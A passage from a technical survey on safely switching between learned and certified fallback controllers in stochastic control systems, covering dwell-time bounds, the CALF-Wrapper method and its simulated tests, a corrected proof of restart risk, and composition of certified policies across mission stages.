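after five switches and 12% after ten, and after 22 switches it exceeds 100%. The bound on the expected time grows by the same factor. Without a limit on N, nothing remains of either, which is why counting interruptions matters when a learned policy may break in on a fallback.

### Dwell time

Unrestricted switching can cause failure as well as delay. Suppose the state is a point (a, b). Policy 1 moves it to (2b, 0) and policy 2 moves it to (0, 2a). Either policy alone brings every starting point to (0, 0) within two steps. But if they alternate from (0, 1), starting with policy 1, the point moves to (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0) and (0, 16), doubling its distance from the origin at each step. If the failure set is everything more than 10 away from the origin, the run fails at the fourth step, although neither policy alone would have taken the point more than 2 away.

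A minimum dwell time prevents this by requiring each policy to stay in control for at least a set number of steps. In the example, two steps are enough because the point is then at the origin. In general, the dwell time must be long enough for the danger level to fall by as much as the last switch may have raised it.

The calculation is simplest when V shrinks by a fixed factor on average, E[V(x′)] ≤ ρV(x) with ρ < 1. If a switch can multiply the danger level by at most μ, a dwell time of k steps offsets it when

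μρᵏ ≤ 1, or k ≥ ln μ / ln(1/ρ).

The corridor certificate has ρ = 0.867. For μ = 1.2 the formula gives 1.27, so a dwell time of two steps is enough, and the 2% bound then holds for any number of switches. The proof uses V multiplied by 1/ρ for each step since the last switch, up to k steps. This product doesn't rise on average between switches, and at a switch, removing the k factors of 1/ρ offsets the growth by a factor of μ. Because two steps are more than the formula requires, some decrease is left over, and the run still ends with probability 1.

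Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues show in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* that an ordinary certificate, which falls by a fixed amount, also shrinks by at least the factor 1 − ε/M. But this factor can be very close to 1. With the corridor's ε = 0.044 and M = 27, it is 0.9984, which gives a dwell time of 111 steps instead of two. The robot usually reaches its goal long before that.

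The use of one certificate per policy comes from the theory of switched systems, where it is known as the method of multiple Lyapunov functions. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999), use it to relax the fixed dwell time. They allow some quick switches, as long as the number of switches in any period of length t is at most

N₀ + t/τ,

where τ is the average dwell time and N₀, the chatter bound, limits bursts. They prove that if each linear subsystem is stable, a large enough τ keeps the switched system stable for every N₀. They work in continuous time without noise, but the reason is the same in whole steps. After t steps V has grown by at most μ to the power N₀ + t/τ and shrunk by ρᵗ, so

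V(xₜ) ≤ μ^N₀ (ρμ^(1/τ))ᵗ V(x₀).

This tends to zero if τ > ln μ / ln(1/ρ), the same threshold as before. Allowing bursts of switches adds a factor of μ^N₀. Under noise, the argument that multiplies V by a factor for every unused switch still works, with the allowance of switches growing by 1/τ per step up to N₀. For μ = 1.2, N₀ = 5 and an average dwell time of two steps, the factor μ^N₀ raises a 2% failure bound to 5%, which now covers an unlimited number of switches.

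*Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) gives a counterexample in which a dwell time that is long enough for stability when fixed is too short as an average. It also gives necessary and sufficient conditions on multiple Lyapunov functions for stability under an average dwell time. For linear systems, *Investigating Average Dwell-Time Constraints on Multiple Lyapunov Functions for Switched Linear Systems* (Andersen and Hafstein, 2025) uses standard optimisation methods to search for the functions and the dwell time together, and tests this approach on four examples.

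A dwell time can compromise safety because it keeps a policy in control even when the policy is doing badly. Hespanha and Morse point out that in a nonlinear system, the state may diverge to infinity before the dwell time ends. Their alternative is hysteresis, in which the supervisor changes controllers only when another controller's error score is lower by a fixed factor. A larger factor makes switching slower on average but doesn't set a minimum time between switches. With reach-avoid certificates, the dwell time is needed only before switches that may raise the danger level. Switches that lower it, such as an emergency handover, can happen immediately.

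### Random switching

Switching can also be random, for example when a faulty radio link affects which controller's commands arrive. In *On Stability of Randomly Switched Nonlinear Systems*, Chatterjee and Liberzon (2007) study random switching between stable, deterministic subsystems and prove that the state converges to the target with probability 1 if many switches in a short time are unlikely enough.

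Convergence with probability 1 does little to limit the probability of failure on the way. In the doubling example, let policy 1 take the first step from (0, 1), and let control switch to the other policy before each later step with probability 0.6. With probability 1, one policy eventually acts twice in a row, which brings the point to the origin. But if control switches before each of the next three steps, which happens with probability 0.6³ ≈ 22%, the point reaches a distance of 16. The expected distance grows by 20% per step. If the switching probability is 0.1 instead, the probability of this failure is 0.1%.

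Chatterjee and Liberzon (2008), in *Stabilizing Randomly Switched Systems*, drop the requirement that every subsystem be stable. To see why this can work, suppose one function V shrinks by 20% per step in a good mode and grows by 30% in a bad one, and each step is in the bad mode with probability 0.2, independently of earlier steps. V's expected growth factor per step is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.9, so V still falls on average.

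The 2007 theorem assumes that switching is independent of the state, which fits random faults better than a supervisor. A supervisor switches based on the state, and may do so exactly where the new certificate is much larger than the old one. In that case, a low average switching frequency does not ensure that the guarantee holds.

### Switching with unknown dynamics

Calculating a dwell time normally requires a model. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, June 2026) describes a way to learn the dwell time during operation for systems with several linear modes whose dynamics are unknown. An outside party decides the order of the modes and reveals only the next one. The controller chooses when to switch and how to act until then. The paper's example is a patient receiving a series of treatments, who may be left unstable if the treatment changes too early.

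Their safety requirement is that the expected squared distance from the origin shrinks by a factor α from one switch to the next, apart from a term for the noise. Each mode has a Lyapunov function xᵀPx, where P is a matrix. Let κ be the ratio of P's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, which measures how unevenly the function weights different directions, and let η be the fraction by which the function is sure to fall per step without noise. If the dynamics are known, a sufficient dwell time in mode i before switching to mode j is

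[ln κᵢ + ln κⱼ + ln(1/α)] / ln(1/(1 − ηᵢ)),

or one step if that is longer. With κ = 3 in both modes, η = 0.2 and α = 0.5, this is 13 steps.

When the dynamics are unknown, the algorithm starts with a rough estimate of each mode and a fallback controller known to stabilise that mode. At every switch it checks whether it has enough data on the current mode. If it does, it computes a new controller from the data, allowing for the remaining uncertainty. Otherwise it uses the fallback. It then calculates the dwell time from the Lyapunov functions of the controllers it will use in this mode and the next. It keeps the feedback rule fixed until the next switch and adds small random inputs to keep learning. Chekan and colleagues prove that the learned controllers and the dwell times are valid with high probability. The number of periods that need the fallback grows only with a power of the logarithm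 of the number of switches.

They also bound the regret, the extra cost compared with a controller that knows the dynamics and follows the same dwell-time rule. Leaving out logarithms, it grows at most like

|M|^(1/4) n^(3/4) + b,

where |M| is the number of modes, n the number of switches, and b the number of "malignant" switches. A switch is malignant unless the new mode is at most as costly as the old one from every state. The first term would make the average regret per switch shrink towards zero, but the second prevents this when the system keeps returning to the same modes. If two modes have different costs, a switch from one to the other and back includes at least one malignant switch. At least half of the switches are then malignant, and the bound grows in proportion to n.

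The safety guarantee is also weaker than a reach-avoid probability. It has no goal set, and it bounds only the mean squared distance at the moments of switching. If α is 0.5 and the noise term is 0.5 square metres, the mean squared distance settles at no more than 1 square metre. By Markov's inequality, the system is then more than 5 metres away at any given late switch with probability at most 4%. The probability that this happens at least once in ten such switches is bounded only by 40%, and that bound doesn't cover the steps between switches.

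## A wrapper that lets the learned policy interrupt the fallback finitely often

Bounds for repeated switching weaken with every switch that may raise the danger level, so they need a limit on the number of switches. CALF-Wrapper, the method that Malaniya and colleagues published in November 2026, sets such a limit without a model of the system. It takes a trained network, the network's critic and a fallback controller, and decides at each step whether the network or the fallback acts. The network may interrupt the fallback many times, but with probability 1 only finitely often.

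### The switching rule

The wrapper stores one number, v_best, which starts as the critic's value at the initial state. At each step it goes through these rules in order:

1. In the goal set, the fallback acts.
2. If the critic's value v(x) at the current state is at least v_best + ν, the learned policy acts and v_best rises to v(x). The threshold ν is a fixed positive number.
3. Otherwise the learned policy acts with probability ρₜ, and v_best stays the same.
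4. In all remaining cases the fallback acts.

A designer may extend rule 1 to a neighbourhood of the goal set, or drop it. The probabilities ρₜ must have a finite sum over an infinite run. Malaniya and colleagues use ρₜ = p_relax λᵗ, where p_relax is the initial trust in the network and λ < 1 sets how fast it fades. For p_relax = 1 and λ = 0.95, the sum is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

Suppose that ν is 5, that rule 3 never fires, and that the critic's values along a run are −100, −97, −94, −96 and −88. The fallback acts on the first two steps because neither value reaches −95. The learned policy acts at −94, which becomes the new v_best. The fallback acts at −96, and the learned policy acts again at −88, which is above the new threshold of −89.

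The rule depends only on the state, not on the action the network proposes. A high critic value is evidence that the run has gone well so far but does not show that the network's next action is harmless. The value-preserving rule for a one-way handover tests the action itself, which requires a model. CALF-Wrapper needs only one critic evaluation, and a full decision took at most 0.27 milliseconds on average on a desktop graphics card.

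### Why the fallback eventually keeps control

Call every step on which the learned policy acts an interruption. Rule 2 can cause only finitely many, because each one raises v_best by at least ν and v_best can never exceed the critic's upper limit v_max. From a start x₀ there are at most

(v_max − v(x₀))/ν

of them. A neural network may have no upper limit, so the wrapper clips its output. In three of the four test tasks no reward is ever positive, so the true value cannot exceed 0 and clipping there loses nothing. In the fourth, the limit is the 50 points for the treasure.

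Rule 3 causes at most ρ₀ + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … interruptions on average. This sum is finite, and a count with a finite average is finite with probability 1, so the total number of interruptions is finite with probability 1.

The rest of the proof applies the fallback's certificate at a fixed step k, as for a handover. Suppose that the fallback is stationary and converges with probability at least 1 − ε from every state. Let F_k be the event that the learned policy never acts from step k onwards, and D the event that the run does not converge. Then

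P(D and F_k) ≤ ε.

Because there are only finitely many interruptions, P(F_k) tends to 1 as k grows. Hence P(D) ≤ ε, so the wrapped system inherits the fallback's convergence, and the zero-one argument reduces ε to 0.

The proof does not require the critic to be accurate. It would hold even if the critic returned random numbers, as long as they had an upper limit. The critic's values determine only when the interruptions happen, which affects the reward and the time to the goal.

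### Earlier versions of the idea

CALF stands for "critic as Lyapunov function". In the original version by Osinenko and colleagues, the critic estimates future cost and keeps learning during operation. At each step, the algorithm searches for new critic weights that make the estimated cost at least a fixed amount lower than at the last successful search. If the search succeeds, the algorithm applies the learned action; otherwise, it applies the fallback. The estimate must stay positive, so the search can succeed only finitely many times, and the combined policy keeps the fallback's convergence. This result covers systems without noise.

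*A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees* (Yaremenko, Dobriborsci and colleagues, 2024) extended it to noisy systems and tested CALF on a real wheeled robot. With few training episodes, CALF achieved a lower total cost than PPO, a standard training algorithm. However, the proof conditions on the time of the last successful update and then applies the fallback's 1 − ε guarantee from there. That time is not a stopping time, because knowing that no update will follow gives information about the rest of the run. For example, if a fallback stalled in 5% of its runs and the critic improved only in the others, the runs without further updates would include all the stalled ones. The conclusion is still correct for a stationary fallback, because the zero-one argument rules out permanent stalls. The later proof avoids the problem by fixing the step k in advance.

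*Multi-CALF* (Malaniya, Bolychev and colleagues, 2025) gives each policy its own critic and stored best value. The learned policy may act, with a summable probability, only when its critic has improved by a larger fraction than the certified policy's. Interruptions are again finite in number. Comparing fractions assumes positive values. When a critic improves from −100 to −90, dividing the gain of 10 by −100 makes it look like a loss. In the one experiment, with a simulated hopping robot, the combination averaged a return of 1,719, compared with 1,684 and 1,632 for the two policies alone. Both policies were trained networks, and the one used as the certified policy had no certificate, so the experiment did not test the guarantee.

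### What a restart costs

Convergence depends only on what happens after the last interruption. Bounds on distance or arrival time also depend on what happens before it, because every interruption starts a new run of the fallback, with a new chance of failure.

Suppose a fallback takes a vehicle from 1 metre to 1.5 metres from its goal. From there it goes straight to 0 with probability 0.95. With probability 0.05 it goes to 2 metres, then to 10, and only then to 0. The learned policy moves the vehicle from 0 back to 1. One run of the fallback includes the excursion to 10 metres with probability 5%. Ten interruptions make eleven runs, so the probability of at least one excursion is

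1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 43%.

After a hundred interruptions it is above 99%. The vehicle still ends up at 0 every time, once the interruptions stop.

Under rule 1, the learned policy could not act at distance 0, which would prevent this particular loop. An interruption just before arrival would have the same effect.

### A theorem that did not count the restarts

In a May 2025 preprint, Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues claimed that finite-time guarantees also carry over to the wrapped system with the same probability. If the fallback has the intermediate certificate, which keeps the distance below β with probability at least 1 − ε, their theorem gives a maximum distance that the wrapped system never exceeds, with probability at least 1 − ε, however many restarts occur.

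The example contradicts this, setting aside technical details such as the paper's assumption that the next state has a probability density. Its fallback meets the certificate with ε = 0.05 and a β that keeps runs below 2 metres if they start at 1 or 1.5 metres. For a start at 2 metres, β has to allow distances up to 10 metres. The preprint's wrapper had no rule 1, and it allowed a schedule that always accepts the learned policy at distance 0 during the first 50 steps, long enough for at least ten interruptions, and never accepts it at random afterwards. With a critic that rates closer states higher, the theorem would then guarantee that the vehicle stays below 2 metres with probability at least 95%, but the true probability is at most 57%.

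The last step of the proof wrongly applies a bound for a single run of the fallback to all the runs together. Adding up the risks of the individual runs would fix this. If C is the expected number of fallback runs, the probability that any of them breaks its bound is at most Cε. For ε = 0.05 and C = 31, Cε is 1.55, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds 1. Keeping the total risk below 5% would require ε below 0.0016.

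The preprint also gave a time after which the system would stay close to the goal. It derived this time from the number of critic interruptions, but a limit on their number does not limit when they happen. The critic's value can rise slowly while the vehicle is near the goal and cross the threshold a thousand steps later, and the learned policy may then drive the vehicle away.

### Counting them

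The 2026 theorem uses the expected-distance bound β(d, t) instead. It also requires a limit on how far from the goal set the fallback's runs can begin. The wrapper must therefore switch off random acceptance wherever the critic's value is below its value at the start. Rule 2 satisfies this restriction automatically, because v_best never falls. If the region where the critic's value is at least its value at the start is bounded, and noise can move the system only a bounded distance in one step, then every run of the fallback starts within some fixed distance δ of the goal set.

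Let τ be the largest possible number of critic interruptions. A run of the fallback starts either at the beginning or right after an interruption, so the expected number of runs is at most

C = 1 + τ + ρ₀ + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …

For any target distance r and number of steps ℓ, Markov's inequality implies that a run of the fallback is still farther than r from the goal set after ℓ steps with probability at most β(δ, ℓ)/r. Summing this bound over the expected number of runs shows that the probability of this happening in any run is at most C β(δ, ℓ)/r, even if the runs are not independent.

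It remains to show that some run lasts ℓ steps. Let Q(t) be the probability that no random acceptance happens from step t onwards. If none does, there are at most τ + t interruptions in total, counting all t early steps as possible ones. They cut the remaining steps into at most τ + t + 1 runs of the fallback. Among the first

H = (τ + t + 1)ℓ

steps, at least one run must therefore contain ℓ steps in a row, since otherwise there would be too few steps to fill H. Together this gives

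P(within r of the goal set by step H) ≥ Q(t) − C β(δ, ℓ)/r.

As t and ℓ grow, the right-hand side tends to 1, so with probability 1 the system eventually comes within r of its goal. For any finite time, the restarts lower the bound through C and lengthen the time through H.

### The bound in numbers

Take β(d, t) = d × 0.9ᵗ, δ = 2, a target distance of 0.1, τ = 10, p_relax = 1 and λ = 0.95. The random acceptances add 20 to the expected number of runs, so C = 1 + 10 + 20 = 31. With t = 117 and ℓ = 90, the three parts are as follows:

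- A formula in the paper gives Q(117) ≥ 0.951.
- The late runs cost 31 × 2 × 0.9⁹⁰/0.1 ≈ 0.047.
- The time limit is H = (10 + 117 + 1) × 90 = 11,520 steps.

Therefore, by step 11,520, the system comes within 0.1 of its goal set with probability at least 90%. Other choices of t and ℓ reduce this number of steps by less than 2%. Starting from distance 2, the fallback alone needs only 51 steps for the same probability.

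Most of this gap arises because the proof treats each of the first 117 steps as if it could cut off a separate run of 90 steps. Counting from step 117 is enough. At most 10 interruptions occur from then on, so the next 11 × 90 = 990 steps must contain a run of the required length. The same probability then holds by step 117 + 990 = 1,107.

This improvement disappears when the critic causes most of the interruptions. On the pendulum, the recommended threshold is ν = 0.0155. If the critic's values range over 100 points, τ is 6,450, and with the same β, δ and λ the theorem guarantees the same probability only after more than 880,000 steps, which is more than 12 hours at the pendulum's 20 steps per second.

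The bound on excursions is weaker still. The theorem limits the expected distance at every step to

δ + C β(δ, 0) = 2 + 31 × 2 = 64.

Markov's inequality and a sum over the steps limit the probability of going beyond a distance R at any time in the first 200 steps to 5% only if R is at least about 257,000, even though the real risk may be tiny at smaller distances.

The theorem's guarantee that the system also stays near the goal requires the fallback to act without interruption everywhere within r of the goal set, which an extended rule 1 ensures. It also requires the sum of β over all times to be finite. With the numbers above, the system has at least a 90% probability of staying within 0.1 of the goal set forever from step 23,808 at the latest. The proof first shows that the system comes within 0.0000065 of the goal set, which makes a later excursion to 0.1 unlikely.

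A fallback with the certain bound avoids almost all of these losses. If the distance under the fallback never exceeds β, no number of restarts can take the system beyond the larger of δ and β(δ, 0), which is 2 in the example. The term with C also disappears. Restarts then delay arrival but no longer add to the risk. The run length drops to ℓ = 29, and the paper's formula for H gives arrival by step 3,712 with probability at least 95%.

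### Four simulated tasks

Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper on the pendulum, the underwater vehicle, the treasure-collecting robot and a pole that has to swing up on a moving cart. From one training run per task, they took three copies of the network and its critic, with low, medium and high returns. They ran the wrapper in six modes, with 100 trials for each combination.

The modes differ in how much they rely on rule 3. Conservative mode never accepts at random. For the other five, p_relax is 1 and λ is set so that random acceptance alone would give the learned policy at least a certain share of the steps: 10% in Guarded, 35% in Moderate, 50% in Balanced, 70% in High and 95% in Almost Open. The actual share also depends on rule 1, which lowers it, and rule 2, which raises it.

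The pendulum results show the mean return and, in brackets, the percentage of trials that ended in the goal set. PPO-Lagrangian is a separately trained network.

| Controller | Low-return copy | Medium-return copy | High-return copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | −373 (100%) | −373 (100%) | −373 (100%) |
| Conservative | −372 (100%) | −254 (100%) | −215 (100%) |
| Guarded | −376 (100%) | −258 (100%) | −203 (100%) |
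| Moderate | −527 (99%) | −387 (99%) | −215 (100%) |
| Balanced | −675 (72%) | −482 (94%) | −220 (100%) |
| High | −889 (12%) | −592 (44%) | −274 (92%) |
| Almost Open | −1,051 (2%) | −674 (3%) | −306 (84%) |
| Network alone | −1,096 (0%) | −703 (0%) | −341 (77%) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −1,148 (0%) | −360 (70%) | −274 (100%) |

Conservative and Guarded reached the goal in every trial, on all four tasks and with all three copies. By the binomial bound, each set of 100 successful trials supports a success rate of at least about 97% for starting states drawn in the same way.

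The more open modes often failed when the network was poor. With the low-return copy for the underwater vehicle, High succeeded in 18% of trials and Almost Open in 10%. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the system's eventual behaviour, while the trials have a time limit. On the pendulum, Guarded has λ = 0.95, so with probability 95% the random interruptions are over by step 117 of a 200-step trial. Almost Open has λ = 0.99948 and needs about 20,000 steps to reach the same probability, so within a trial it is almost the same as running the network alone.

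For the same reason, it helps to use up the random acceptances early. A high initial trust that fades quickly leaves the end of the trial to the fallback. When Malaniya and colleagues varied p_relax while keeping the expected share of steps fixed, they found no significant loss of reliability at p_relax = 1, and several significant gains.

The wrapper can have a 100% success rate and still earn a lower return than the fallback. With the low-return copy for the underwater vehicle, Conservative mode left 89% of the steps to the fallback, yet the return fell from −660 to −1,148. In Guarded mode it fell to −1,889. Across all tasks and modes, the wrapper's return with low-return copies was significantly worse than the fallback's in 15 of 24 comparisons and better in one. With high-return copies, it was significantly better in 23 of 24.

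With those high-return copies, the wrapper earned significantly more than both the network and the fallback in nine of the 24 comparisons. On the underwater task, for example, Guarded averaged −498, compared with −539 for the network and −660 for the fallback. Evidently, a few network actions early in a run can capture much of the network's advantage, while the fallback finishes the task more reliably. The significance tests account only for variation between starting states. Because each task had only one training run, they do not show how often another network would bring the same benefit.

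The threshold ν seems easy to choose. Malaniya and colleagues set it to the range of the reward near the goal, so that small fluctuations there do not return control to the network. With the high-return copies in Conservative mode, they varied ν from 1/16 to 1,024 times this recommended value. The success rate stayed at 100% throughout, and the returns for the underwater vehicle and the robot worsened only once ν reached about 16 times the recommended value.

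### Constrained training as an alternative

A designer can also build the goal into training. The Lagrangian methods in the comparison maximise the reward subject to a failure rate of at most 5%. They subtract a penalty for failure from the training objective. They raise the penalty's weight while failures are too frequent and lower it when failures are rare. This produces a single network that needs no fallback during operation.

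After full training, these networks reached the goal in 100% of trials on three tasks and in 99% on the treasure task. Earlier in training, at the low-return stage, they reached it in 0% of trials on the pendulum, 97% on the cart, 1% for the underwater vehicle and 79% for the robot, while Guarded succeeded in every trial. Guarded also had the higher mean return on all four tasks at the low- and high-return stages, and on two at the medium stage.

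The comparison favours the wrapper because, unlike constrained training, it starts with a controller that already solves the task. On the pendulum with the low-return copy, the fallback alone does as well as Guarded. The results at the high-return stage are more informative, and the methods differ there mainly in return. Of the two, only constrained training can be used for a task without a good fallback.

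### Errors in the critic

Since the proof does not rely on the critic's accuracy, the critic's errors should mainly affect the return. To check this, Malaniya and colleagues added normally distributed noise to the critic's values in Conservative mode, with standard deviations of 2, 20 and 200 times ν. Every trial still reached the goal. Returns changed little up to 20ν. At 200ν, the underwater vehicle's mean return fell from −560 to −658 and the robot's from 23 to −22, close to the fallback's return when used alone.

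This decline occurs because one large positive error raises v_best. Later values can then seldom exceed it by ν, so such errors tend to give more control to the fallback, which has the guarantee.

The noise levels are less extreme than they sound because ν is small. On the pendulum, where typical returns are in the hundreds, 200ν is only 3.1 points. The noise was also independent from step to step. A critic that consistently overestimates values in one region would be a harder test, since it could trigger interruptions exactly where the network does the most harm.

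### No protection against failure on the way

CALF-Wrapper has no failure set, and Malaniya and colleagues state that their results do not establish collision avoidance or any other safety property. If some states are fatal, even a finite number of interruptions can be too many. For example, if each of 20 interruptions carries a 1% risk of a crash, the total risk is about 18%. The convergence theorem does not cover this case, because the fallback cannot converge after a crash.

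The fallback's property is also an assumption in all four tasks. For the treasure robot, it holds only because the simulation ends on arrival. The robot cannot stop, so in open space it would eventually circle the goal at 0.15 metres per second while turning at π/2 radians per second. That circle's radius is 0.15/(π/2), or about 9.5 centimetres, which is larger than the goal set's radius of 5 centimetres. The finite-time theorem also restricts random acceptance. By default, the implementation accepts at random in every state, which violates that restriction in every mode except Conservative.

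All tests of the wrapper so far have been simulations. Malaniya and colleagues name physical experiments as the next step, along with an extension that also guarantees that states and actions satisfy constraints.

With a model and a reach-avoid supermartingale V for the fallback, such an extension is fairly direct. Let the wrapper accept a learned action only if it also satisfies E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x). Then V never rises on average, whichever controller acts, and the usual argument bounds the probability of failure by 1/M for any number of interruptions. Each step of the fallback still lowers V by ε on average, so the fallback acts for at most 1/ε steps on average before the run ends. The interruptions add only their own steps, which gives

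E[T] ≤ 1/ε + E[N],

where T is the length of the run and N the number of interruptions.

In the corridor, the certificate V(i) = 3^(i − 2) has M = 27 and 1/ε = 22.5, and the learned policy's sprints pass the test at every position. With τ = 10 and random acceptances that add up to 20, the robot reaches its goal before failure with probability at least 96.3%, in at most 52.5 steps on average. These bounds require the model and the certificate, and CALF-Wrapper was meant to work without either.

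## Running certified policies in sequence

Many missions have stages, such as leaving a harbour, crossing a channel and docking. A designer may have a separate policy for each stage, with its own goal set, failure set and bound. A supervisor runs the first policy until the system reaches that policy's goal set, then starts the second, and so on. Control never returns to an earlier policy, so the system cannot loop endlessly between two good policies. The bounds multiply to give a bound for the whole mission, provided that each policy hands over in a state that the next policy's guarantee covers.

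### The product rule

Suppose that the policy for stage i reaches its goal set Gᵢ before its failure set Fᵢ with probability at least qᵢ from every state in a starting set Sᵢ. The entry condition is that each goal set lies inside the next starting set:

Gᵢ ⊆ Sᵢ₊₁.

If the mission starts in S₁, all k stages succeed with probability at least q₁ × q₂ × … × q_k.

To prove this for two stages, let τ be the first time the system enters G₁, and let A be the event that this happens before any failure. Let p₂(x) be the probability that the second policy succeeds from state x. As with a handover to a fallback, the strong Markov property implies that the probability that both stages succeed is the average of p₂(x_τ) over all runs, counting runs outside A as 0. In every run in A, x_τ lies in G₁ and hence in S₂, so p₂(x_τ) is at least q₂. The average is therefore at least q₂ × P(A), which is at least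 q₁q₂. Repeating the argument extends the bound one stage at a time.

The stages need not be independent. A gust in the first stage may well affect where the second stage starts, but q₂ holds from every state where the second stage can start.

If each stage has a 95% success guarantee, the guarantee for three stages in sequence is 0.95³, or 85.7%, and for ten it is 59.9%. To guarantee 95% overall, each of three stages needs 0.95^(1/3), or 98.3%, and each of ten needs 99.5%. Deadlines add, so if each of three stages has a 200-step deadline, the combined guarantee is for completing all three within 600 steps.

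### Bounds that hold only on average

The rule fails if q₂ is an average over starting states. Suppose the first stage is complete when the system reaches any point in a doorway. The second policy succeeds half the time from the leftmost tenth of the doorway and always succeeds from the rest. A tester who picks starting points evenly across the doorway measures a success rate of 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 95%. But if the first policy has learned to cut the corner, it always enters through the leftmost tenth. If the first stage also succeeds 95% of the time, the mission succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5%, while the rule gives 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.3%.

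The tester could instead start the second-stage trials wherever the first policy leaves the vehicle. That gives a valid bound for this pair of policies, but retraining the first policy would invalidate it, unlike a bound that holds from every state in the doorway.

The goal set must also restrict everything that matters to the next policy, including speed. For a ball rolling through a simulated labyrinth, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) counts a stage as complete only when the ball is within 0.5 metres of the exit point and moving at no more than 0.5 metres per second.

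A larger handover set is easier for the first policy to reach but harder to certify as a starting set for the second. A reach-avoid supermartingale V bounds the probability of failing from state x by V(x)/M. Restricting the handover set to states where the second policy's V is at most 0.5, instead of 1, therefore halves that stage's failure bound, but it makes the set harder for the first policy to reach.

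### Learning a certified policy for each edge

Žikelić and colleagues automate this approach in a method called CLAPS. The user writes the task in a small language, SPECTRL, which can express reaching a region, staying within safe states on the way, doing one task after another, and doing either of two tasks. An example is "reach the charger without touching a wall, then reach either dock".

Software translates the task into a graph without cycles. Each vertex is a region of the state space, and each edge is a reach-avoid task from one region to another. Each region is the goal set for the edges that lead into it and the starting set for the edges that leave it, so the entry condition always holds.

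The algorithm works through the vertices in order, starting with the initial region, and stores the highest probability it can prove of reaching each one. For each edge into a new vertex from an earlier one, it trains a policy and a certificate together and uses binary search to find the highest probability it can certify. It multiplies this probability by the earlier vertex's stored value, then stores the largest of these products for the new vertex. If a vertex's value is below the probability required for the whole task, the algorithm trains no policies for the edges that leave it, because multiplying by more probabilities cannot raise the value. At the end, it traces the best path back from the final region.

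Žikelić and colleagues tested CLAPS in one environment, a square of three by three rooms in which random noise disturbs the agent at every step. The agent has to get from the bottom-left room to the top-right one without touching a wall. Their earlier method, which learns a single policy and certificate for the whole task, found no certificate, and in plotted runs its policy sometimes hit a wall. CLAPS had up to four hours for each edge and found this route:

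| Edge | Certified probability |
|---|---|
| Bottom left to middle left | 72.3% |
| Middle left to middle right, across two rooms | 61.5% |
| Middle right to top right | 74.5% |
| Whole task | 33.0% |

A 33% guarantee is better than none, but few operators would accept it. A 95% guarantee over three edges would require 98.3% on each, but the best edge in the graph reached only 75.1%. The composed policies never touched a wall in the plotted runs, so loose certificates probably account for much of the gap.

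Adding stages does not always raise the certified probability. A single policy from the bottom-left room to the bottom-right one had a certified probability of 57.7%, while two policies that met in the middle room had 75.1% and 71.4%, for a product of 53.6%. The search also could not certify a policy from the bottom-right room onward. This ruled out the obvious route through that room, which a designer splitting the task by hand might have chosen.

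### A sharper bound for each stage

Since every loss enters the product, Žikelić and colleagues also tighten the bound that a certificate proves. Suppose that V shrinks on average by a factor γ < 1 at each step, and that the system cannot reach the failure level M in fewer than N steps. The quantity V(xₜ)/γᵗ never rises on average and starts at 1 or less. If the run fails at some step t ≥ N, this quantity is then at least M/γᴺ, so

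P(failure) ≤ γᴺ/M.

The old bound was 1/M. A value for N can be computed from the model. If the state moves by at most Δ per step and V has Lipschitz constant L_V, then V rises by at most L_VΔ per step, so N is (M − 1)/(L_VΔ), rounded down.

In the corridor, M is 27, γ is 0.867, and the robot needs at least three slips to fail from position 2, so the failure bound drops from 3.7% to 0.867³/27, or 2.4%. For three such corridors in a row, the guarantee rises from 89.3% to 92.9%, and the true probability of success is 95.7%.

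Žikelić and colleagues describe the improvement as exponential in M. For γ = 0.99, L_VΔ = 0.5 and M = 100, the failure bound falls from 1% to about 0.14%. But the improvement is exponential only if γ stays fixed as M grows, and their verifier instead uses γ = 1 − δ/M, as in the dwell-time calculation. Here δ is the guaranteed average decrease in V per step. The factor γᴺ is then roughly exp(−δ/(L_VΔ)), which does not depend on M. Since V is at most 1 at the start and never negative, δ cannot exceed 1. With L_VΔ = 0.5, the failure bound therefore shrinks by a factor of about seven at best, and by only 10% if δ is 0.05. A verifier that checks γ directly, as the one for logarithmic certificates does, could avoid this limit.

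### Dividing the allowed failure probability

CLAPS certifies the highest probability it can on each edge and then multiplies these probabilities. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) instead starts from the overall requirement and derives what each stage must achieve. The 2023 paper adds a full proof and more experiments.

Each stage c has a contract that specifies an entry set, an exit set, a time limit and a required success probability p_c. The exit set must lie entirely inside or entirely outside each other stage's entry set, so the same stages can follow wherever in the exit set a stage ends. A planner can therefore ignore the exact state and use a small model in which running stage c leads to its exit with probability p_c and to a dead end otherwise. Neary and colleagues prove that if every policy meets its contract from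 every entry state, the real system's success probability is at least as high as the small model predicts. Their proof applies the product argument to each possible route and adds up the results.

An optimisation program then chooses the plan and the values p_c together. It minimises the sum of the p_c, subject to the small model reaching the goal with the required probability. For a single route, the solution is an equal split, which gives the 98.3% for each of three stages. Once training has shown what the policies can do, the program instead minimises the improvement still needed. Each p_c must be at least what the policy already achieves and, once its training budget is spent, at most what it achieved by then. If one of three stages is stuck at 97%, the other two need √(0.95/0.97), or 99.0% each.

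In a grid version of the labyrinth, an action goes wrong 10% of the time, and touching lava ends the run. The required probability of success was 95%. The first plan used four policies to go straight down through two rooms with lava. Two of them soon succeeded almost every time, so the other two each needed to reach about 97.5%. One of those two, in a lava room, was still at 88% when its training budget ran out. The plan could not reach 95% however the requirement was divided among the policies, because a product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor. The program switched to a detour with five other policies at 99% each, and training met the requirement after fewer than two million steps in total.

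A single network for the whole labyrinth needed about 30 million steps. In the version with the rolling ball, the staged system took 450,000 steps, while a single network had not met the requirement after 13 million. Neary and colleagues call the comparison unfair because the staged system starts out knowing the entry and exit sets. The contracts also let the system plan a route through a fourth labyrinth without new training after it had trained in three others built from the same six rooms, an advantage that does not depend on this comparison.

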